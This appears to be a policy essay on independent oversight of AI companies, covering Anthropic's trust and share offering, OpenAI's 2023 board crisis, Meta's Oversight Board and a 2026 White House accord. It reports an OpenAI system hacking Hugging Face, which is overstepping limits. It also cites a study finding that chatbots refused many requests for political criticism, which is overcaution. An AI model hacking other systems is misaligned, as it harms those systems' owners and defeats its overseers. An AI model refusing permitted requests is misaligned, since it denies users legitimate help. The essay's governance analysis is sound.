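The commentary appears at the end of Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year. If the trustees thought a new model was too dangerous to release, they could advise the directors to stop the release and could replace those who refused. Unlike an institutional review board, they could not forbid the release themselves.

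### The criticism, and what the share offering changed

An early critic complained in *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that Anthropic had not published the details of the trust or shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The critic worried most about the rule for changing the trust. Most changes need the trustees' consent, but a large enough supermajority of stockholders can make them without it. Anthropic calls this a "failsafe", because the trust is an experiment and few people get such things right the first time. The required supermajority rises as the trust gains power.

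In a later post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the critic mostly dropped another worry about a clause that lets large stockholders enforce the trust's terms. An independent person had explained that such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if the trust breaks its own rules.

The complaint about secrecy is now largely out of date. On 7 October 2026, loops was still asking Anthropic to publish the trust agreement. Anthropic filed it on 26 October with the documents for its share offering (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*), about three years after announcing the trust.

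The offering also changed who holds power alongside the trust. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) says that the trust will elect a majority of the directors but will have no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally. A single "Class F" share gives the seven co-founders 50.1 per cent of the vote on those matters, which also lets them choose the remaining directors. A separate company holds the share, which lapses if fewer than three founders remain in that company for 90 days. Investors who buy the public shares will generally not be able to change the outcome of any vote.

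Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can now overrule the trust if the employees join them. If so, the offering gives outside investors less chance of abolishing the trust for profit, but it raises the risk that the founders, whose management the trust is supposed to check, will defeat it with only their employees' support.

This also complicates the best defence of the override. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who studied the trust with Idan Reiter before the offering, called the investors' power a "kill switch" and thought it made the arrangement workable. He told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that trustees who feared removal would "back off" if investors really objected to their plans. That would protect investors from reckless trustees, but trustees who back off whenever the stakes are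 high would be of little use in the extreme events for which Anthropic says it needs them.

The trustees' one-year terms raise a similar problem. Morley and colleagues present the short terms as a way to keep trustees accountable, since they must regularly judge one another's work. But a trustee who annoys the others can also lose the seat within a year, whereas members of the Oversight Board serve three-year terms.

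The trustees hold no equity in Anthropic, but they may still have other personal interests in the company. Anthropic had earlier announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a specialist in law and international affairs, was joining the trust. In August 2026 he became the company's first chief global affairs officer (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*). Nothing suggests that he was lenient with the company as a trustee, but others may notice that the role can lead to a senior job there. Barring trustees from taking jobs at the company for a few years after they leave the trust would be a simple remedy.

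Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, called choosing five people for such a role "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He also told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he had seen no explicit rule giving the board the final say on whether to release a dangerous model. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The current membership is evidence for his view, since none of the present four members made a career in AI safety, whereas the original five included Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center.

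The trust's control of the board also weakens an ordinary safeguard. It makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it does not need an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

### Sam Altman's five days

Fried stressed that nobody had yet tested Anthropic's trust. OpenAI's directors tested their power over appointments on 17 November 2023, when they dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They sat on the board of a non-profit that controlled the business, so investors could not vote them out. But nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and investors pressed for Altman's return. He was back four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors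 who had removed him left.

Fried told Gioino that the directors had "achieved the exact opposite of their mission", because Altman stayed while board members and researchers who cared about safety left. That criticism assumes safety was a large part of the directors' motive. Stokel-Walker points out that an independent review instead blamed a breakdown in trust. Either way, the directors had the legal right to choose the chief executive but could not make anyone work for the person they chose.

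Anthropic's trustees would face the same difficulty, and they would also have to persuade or replace directors before anyone could dismiss the chief executive. The founders' voting share would not stop the trust's directors from acting, but staff could still leave.

Fried and Reiter found a similar reversal at the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it accepted independent directors who would protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Unilever overrode them the next year and gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls.

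OpenAI has since added a power that is closer to Feldman's IRB than anything in Anthropic's trust. Since OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation has been able to appoint and remove every director of the business. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's safety thresholds. The committee can do this without dismissing anybody, so it could avoid a repeat of the 2023 crisis over Sam Altman's firing.

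OpenAI's committee is still less independent than the IRB that Feldman described. It belongs to OpenAI's foundation, and most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, though the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, does not. Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. Altman or someone he designates ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee must intervene to stop a release. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that outsiders can hardly judge how well such arrangements work, because the companies don't have to disclose much.

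## Whether the board is a model or a warning for AI companies

Most of the people who recommend the Oversight Board as a model for AI companies sit on it. Carozza and Nossel (2025) drew lessons for AI developers from social media in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media’s Tribulations*. Yoshino and Lemos made the case for the board again in July 2026, and the whole board did so in an open letter dated 1 October. They all have an interest in persuading AI companies, because the board wants to work for those companies and Meta may stop funding it after 2028.

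### What the board's members propose

Yoshino and Lemos were replying to an essay by Dario Amodei, who had asked whether AI companies would learn social media's lessons before a disaster or after one. They agree with him that AI needs legislation and that legislators are slow. By the time a law deals with one generation of a technology, companies have moved on to the next. They therefore want AI companies to set up independent bodies that take specific decisions and explain them in public. At a minimum, such a body would have:

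- funding that the company cannot take back;
- members from around the world, on fixed and staggered terms, whom nobody can remove without cause;
- a defined remit that can adapt as the company's problems change, and a duty to act;
- published decisions, with reasons;
- a clear line between binding decisions and advice, with a public answer from the company to both.

The body would also control its own membership and judge the company by standards the company could not change for its own convenience. Yoshino and Lemos accept that moderating posts differs from governing AI, but they think the underlying problem is the same, because in both cases a private company has immense power over the public.

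Nossel (2026), in *Tying Tech to the Mast*, also drew on her experience of the board to assess what AI oversight would require. Her title refers to Odysseus, who ordered his sailors to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. A company that accepts binding oversight likewise gives up a choice now because it may choose badly under pressure later. According to Sina Finance (2026), the board added in its open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026), that overseers must be a diverse group and must not work in isolation.

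The Oversight Board would only partly pass these tests. Meta can decline to renew the board's funding and chose many of its first members, although one of them writes in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* that the board now does its own recruiting. Yoshino and Lemos are therefore asking for something stronger than the board they sit on, and the board's record cannot show whether a company would tolerate that.

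Some outsiders support the comparison. A former OpenAI researcher wrote an article called "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made". On the podcast *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026), Klonick said the value of the board's recommendations had surprised her. She had heard praise from outside groups that once doubted the board, and from senior people at Meta who had opposed it while she was watching the company build it. She thought one reason for the change at Meta was that the board does "incredibly hard thinking" for the policy staff. That praise is ambiguous, since an overseer that saves the company work may not be restraining it much.

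### Decisions that a company cannot undo

When the board overturns a removal, Meta restores the post, though the user has lost some of the audience. An AI company may not be able to reverse its worst mistakes. If it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can keep a copy. If it runs the model only on its own servers, it can withdraw the model but cannot undo a hack the model has already carried out. The fake video of the Scottish councillor stayed up for about ten months before the board ordered Meta to remove it. A body that worked at that speed might well review AI models after newer ones had replaced them.

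The founding member who wrote for Just Security concedes that a body that only responds to individual cases after the harm is done is "structurally too slow for AI". An AI board would need the mandate and the money to anticipate risks and issue guidance early. This would abandon much of Feldman's court-like design, because courts wait for disputes to reach them.

Yoshino, who values the board's advice more than its rulings, described a post with a picture of hanging curtains and a caption that together told transgender people to kill themselves. The board ordered Meta to remove it, but Yoshino thought any moderator who looked properly would have done the same. It was more useful to ask whether Meta trained its moderators to recognise coded attacks. Advice like this works well when the same problem recurs thousands of times and the company can correct its mistakes gradually.

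AI companies make many decisions of this kind, because chatbots refuse some requests and answer others, which is close to moderating speech. For the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), its staff asked AI models for material critical of political leaders and governments. On average, the models refused 14 per cent of requests about places with permissive rules on speech and 34 per cent of requests about places with restrictive ones. Bell (2026), in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, described the board as trying to extend its influence beyond Meta. The study is still the best evidence that the board's experience can transfer to AI, because it found a pattern that matters to users in a field the board knows well.

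The decision to train or release a more capable model is much less like moderation. Frazier illustrated the difference to Yoshino with a deliberately exaggerated example, an AI agent that would replace 10,000 jobs in three days. Very few people have the knowledge, time and resources to judge such an agent, whereas almost anyone can see that a post urging people to kill themselves should come down. The company would also probably keep much of the evidence about the agent secret.

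For such decisions, others want overseers who work inside the company before anything goes wrong. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organisations that test AI systems, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* on 18 September 2026. Its signatories asked every frontier AI company to let outside evaluators examine its models, its safeguards and any significant incidents of harm. The evaluators would fully control what they write. AI companies could not own or govern the evaluators' organisations, do other significant business with them or make payment depend on the findings. Each company would use several organisations and let them say where they disagreed.

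Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, compares the plan to the nuclear industry's resident inspectors and doubts that the forum's members are independent enough to carry it out. He argues that many of them grew with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk, and have close ties to the industry. He notes that the head of one organisation, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. The forum's rules on ownership and payment would not solve this, because people can share a company's outlook without taking its money. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are also changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

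A board could still be useful alongside evaluators. The evaluators would establish whether a model can break into a bank, which board members could not do themselves. The board could then decide whether the company had kept its promises and explain its decision to the public.

### Standards that the company cannot rewrite

Yoshino prefers human rights law to ethics, which he finds "too subjective" and "too insular" when a small group of philosophers works it out inside a company. Governments have built up human rights law over decades, and people in very different countries can appeal to it.

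Human rights law gives an overseer a fairly definite test for restrictions on speech. A restriction must rest on a clear rule, and it must be necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. A board could use this test to ask why a chatbot criticises one government and not another. Human rights treaties also protect life and privacy, but nobody can work out from them how small the chance of a catastrophe must be before a company may release a model, or how many tests it should run first. The law could help an AI board decide which harms count, but someone else would have to set those thresholds.

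People who want outside oversight have not agreed on where its standards should come from. In *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (2026), Jason Pielemeier, who directs the Global Network Initiative, a group concerned with human rights in the technology industry, compared four open letters from 2026. He found that all four groups wanted independent oversight and three wanted shared standards, but relatively few people had signed more than one letter, and the groups had different priorities. One letter, with 84 signatories mostly from outside the West, put human rights at the centre, while the evaluators stressed scientific objectivity in theirs.

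Yoshino and Lemos would also accept standards that the company writes itself, if it commits to them in advance. Their example, Meta's Community Standards, is a poor one because Meta rewrote its hate speech rules in January 2025 without asking the board.

Anthropic has published a "constitution" for Claude, a set of principles for how the model should behave, and OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec. According to Frazier, people who worked on these documents admit that small, insular groups drafted them in a rather ad hoc way. Yoshino and Lemos cite Nossel's objection that Anthropic's constitution is unenforceable and does not recognise the rights of Claude's users.

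Another Anthropic document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, shows how easily a company can change a voluntary standard. Anthropic had promised in it not to train or deploy models until it had adequate safeguards, but according to the founding member's article, the company all but removed this promise in February 2026. Its chief scientist said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". A constitution that Anthropic can amend alone is useful because outsiders can quote it against the company, but it is not an outside standard. It would become one if every amendment needed the consent of people Anthropic did not control.

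Some outside standards already exist in ordinary law. In the United States, an employer can be liable for a hiring method that disproportionately excludes a protected group, even if nobody intended it. Yoshino thinks this rule can address much of the discrimination by AI, and he is watching a case against Workday, which sells hiring software, to see whether it does. He is less confident about privacy, because the lawmakers who wrote the existing laws did not foresee how much data AI companies could collect or how detailed a profile of a person they could build from it.

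### Why a company would agree

The board's founders hoped other platforms would join or copy it. Klonick spoke to people at TikTok, YouTube and other companies, and found that many had considered setting up boards. They said they declined mainly because their reputations were not suffering as badly as Meta's, so they did not need one.

Yoshino had hoped that his contacts at companies such as Google, LinkedIn and PayPal would be interested in joining, but the board had one door after another "slammed in our face". He thinks rivals saw the board as Meta's, worried about giving it confidential information, and expected Meta to get the credit for anything the board did well. Rivals could also benefit without joining, because the board publishes its opinions. People at other companies told him they loved the opinions and "totally free ride" on them.

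AI companies would probably have less opportunity to free-ride. A ruling on a slogan or a deepfake helps every platform that carries similar posts, whereas a report on the flaws in one company's model is less helpful to a competitor with a different model. Distrust could be worse, however, because AI companies guard their methods closely and Meta is one of the competitors.

Yoshino concludes that AI companies should share the cost of an oversight body from the start. If Anthropic created one alone and later invited the others to join, he would expect them to refuse, and each company would then need its own. Even with shared funding, he would want more than one body so that none became too powerful. The founding member who wrote for Just Security suggests an industry fund, similar to the universal service funds that helped extend internet access. Such a fund would also reduce the danger of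 depending on a single company, which is the Oversight Board's main weakness. But rivals would have to agree to it at the same time, and Yoshino fears they will not without a crisis comparable to those that moved Facebook to act in 2018. He thinks reports that chatbots had encouraged self-harm were not enough.

By the end of September 2026, the AI companies had a crisis of sorts. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* traces the latest push for safety to an incident in which an OpenAI system hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The companies responded but did not create a board.

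### The White House commitment

On 29 September Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that each company agreed to:

- put "robust internal controls" in place;
- work with an "independent external auditor", who would assess whether the controls were working;
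- set up a committee of its own directors to evaluate the reports of internal and external auditors.

The companies would use the controls to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended. They would also give their oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking into other systems.

This falls well short of what Yoshino and Lemos want. The external auditor is supposed to be independent, but neither Duball nor Rugaber and colleagues describe any rule on who chooses and pays the auditor or what other business the auditor may do with the company. The evaluators had asked for several such rules eleven days earlier. The auditor would also check the company's own controls, so the company would largely set the standard. The reports go to the company's directors, and neither news account mentions a duty to publish them.

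Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way of enforcing it if a company broke it. He said he would name a person to oversee it, and that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". He also said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Competitors have a reason to expose one another's failures, but they would need to see the audits first.

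The commitment improves on the Oversight Board in two ways. Auditors can test a company's controls before anything goes wrong, without waiting for a case. The directors who read the auditors' reports can also stop a release, whereas the Oversight Board can only advise Meta on anything broader than an individual post.

The companies had already taken or promised to take some of the steps. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the framework a positive step in many ways but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Zuckerberg, whose company already follows an outside board's decisions on individual posts, told reporters that the commitment was "a start".

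### Whether private oversight keeps the law away

Critics have long suspected that companies accept private oversight to avoid government oversight. Yoshino had the same worry when he interviewed for a seat on the board, and he kept asking whether its rulings would be binding because he did not want to be "some kind of heat shield for Meta". He now says he has seen no evidence that the board has protected Meta from regulation or slowed the European Union's Digital Services Act, which imposes duties on large platforms.

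The European example is decent evidence, because the EU adopted the act in 2022, when the board had been ruling on cases for more than a year. The United States is harder to judge, because Congress has not passed a comparable law and nobody can know what it would have done without the board. If some legislators decided not to act because they thought the board was dealing with the problem, there would be little evidence of it.

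Yoshino also argues that if the board does not delay legislation, the fair comparison is between having a board and having none, and he thinks even a "keyhole" into Meta is better than nothing. He is right if the board causes no such delay, but his critics dispute that.

The White House commitment is a better example for them than the board. Trump opposes federal legislation on AI, and Duball describes the commitment as a stopgap in the absence of a federal law. On the day of the signing, Trump promised to "never stifle the growth" of the technology. The signatories did say that it might make sense to turn their four steps into law "over time". Until then, each signatory can tell Congress that it has already agreed to outside audits.

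Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, thinks only law can adequately constrain AI companies. He wants legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers, because the companies make unsafe decisions and the American people bear the consequences. An oversight board at one company cannot change that. Anthropic cited its competitors' behaviour as the reason for weakening its safety policy. A board might have held Anthropic to its promise, but it could not have slowed the other companies down. Yoshino largely accepts this. He says only lawmakers can stop a race to the bottom, and he wants private oversight in addition to regulation.

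The remaining dispute is mostly about what to do while legislatures are deadlocked. House Speaker Mike Johnson said after the White House meeting that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of the House's own AI task force, which somewhat supports Yoshino and Lemos's point that legislation is slow. Courts can act under existing laws. In California, a class action accuses OpenAI of breaking a computer-fraud law through the Hugging Face hack, and the plaintiffs argue that the AI's autonomy is no defence. If they win, OpenAI will have to obey a judge it did not choose and does not pay.
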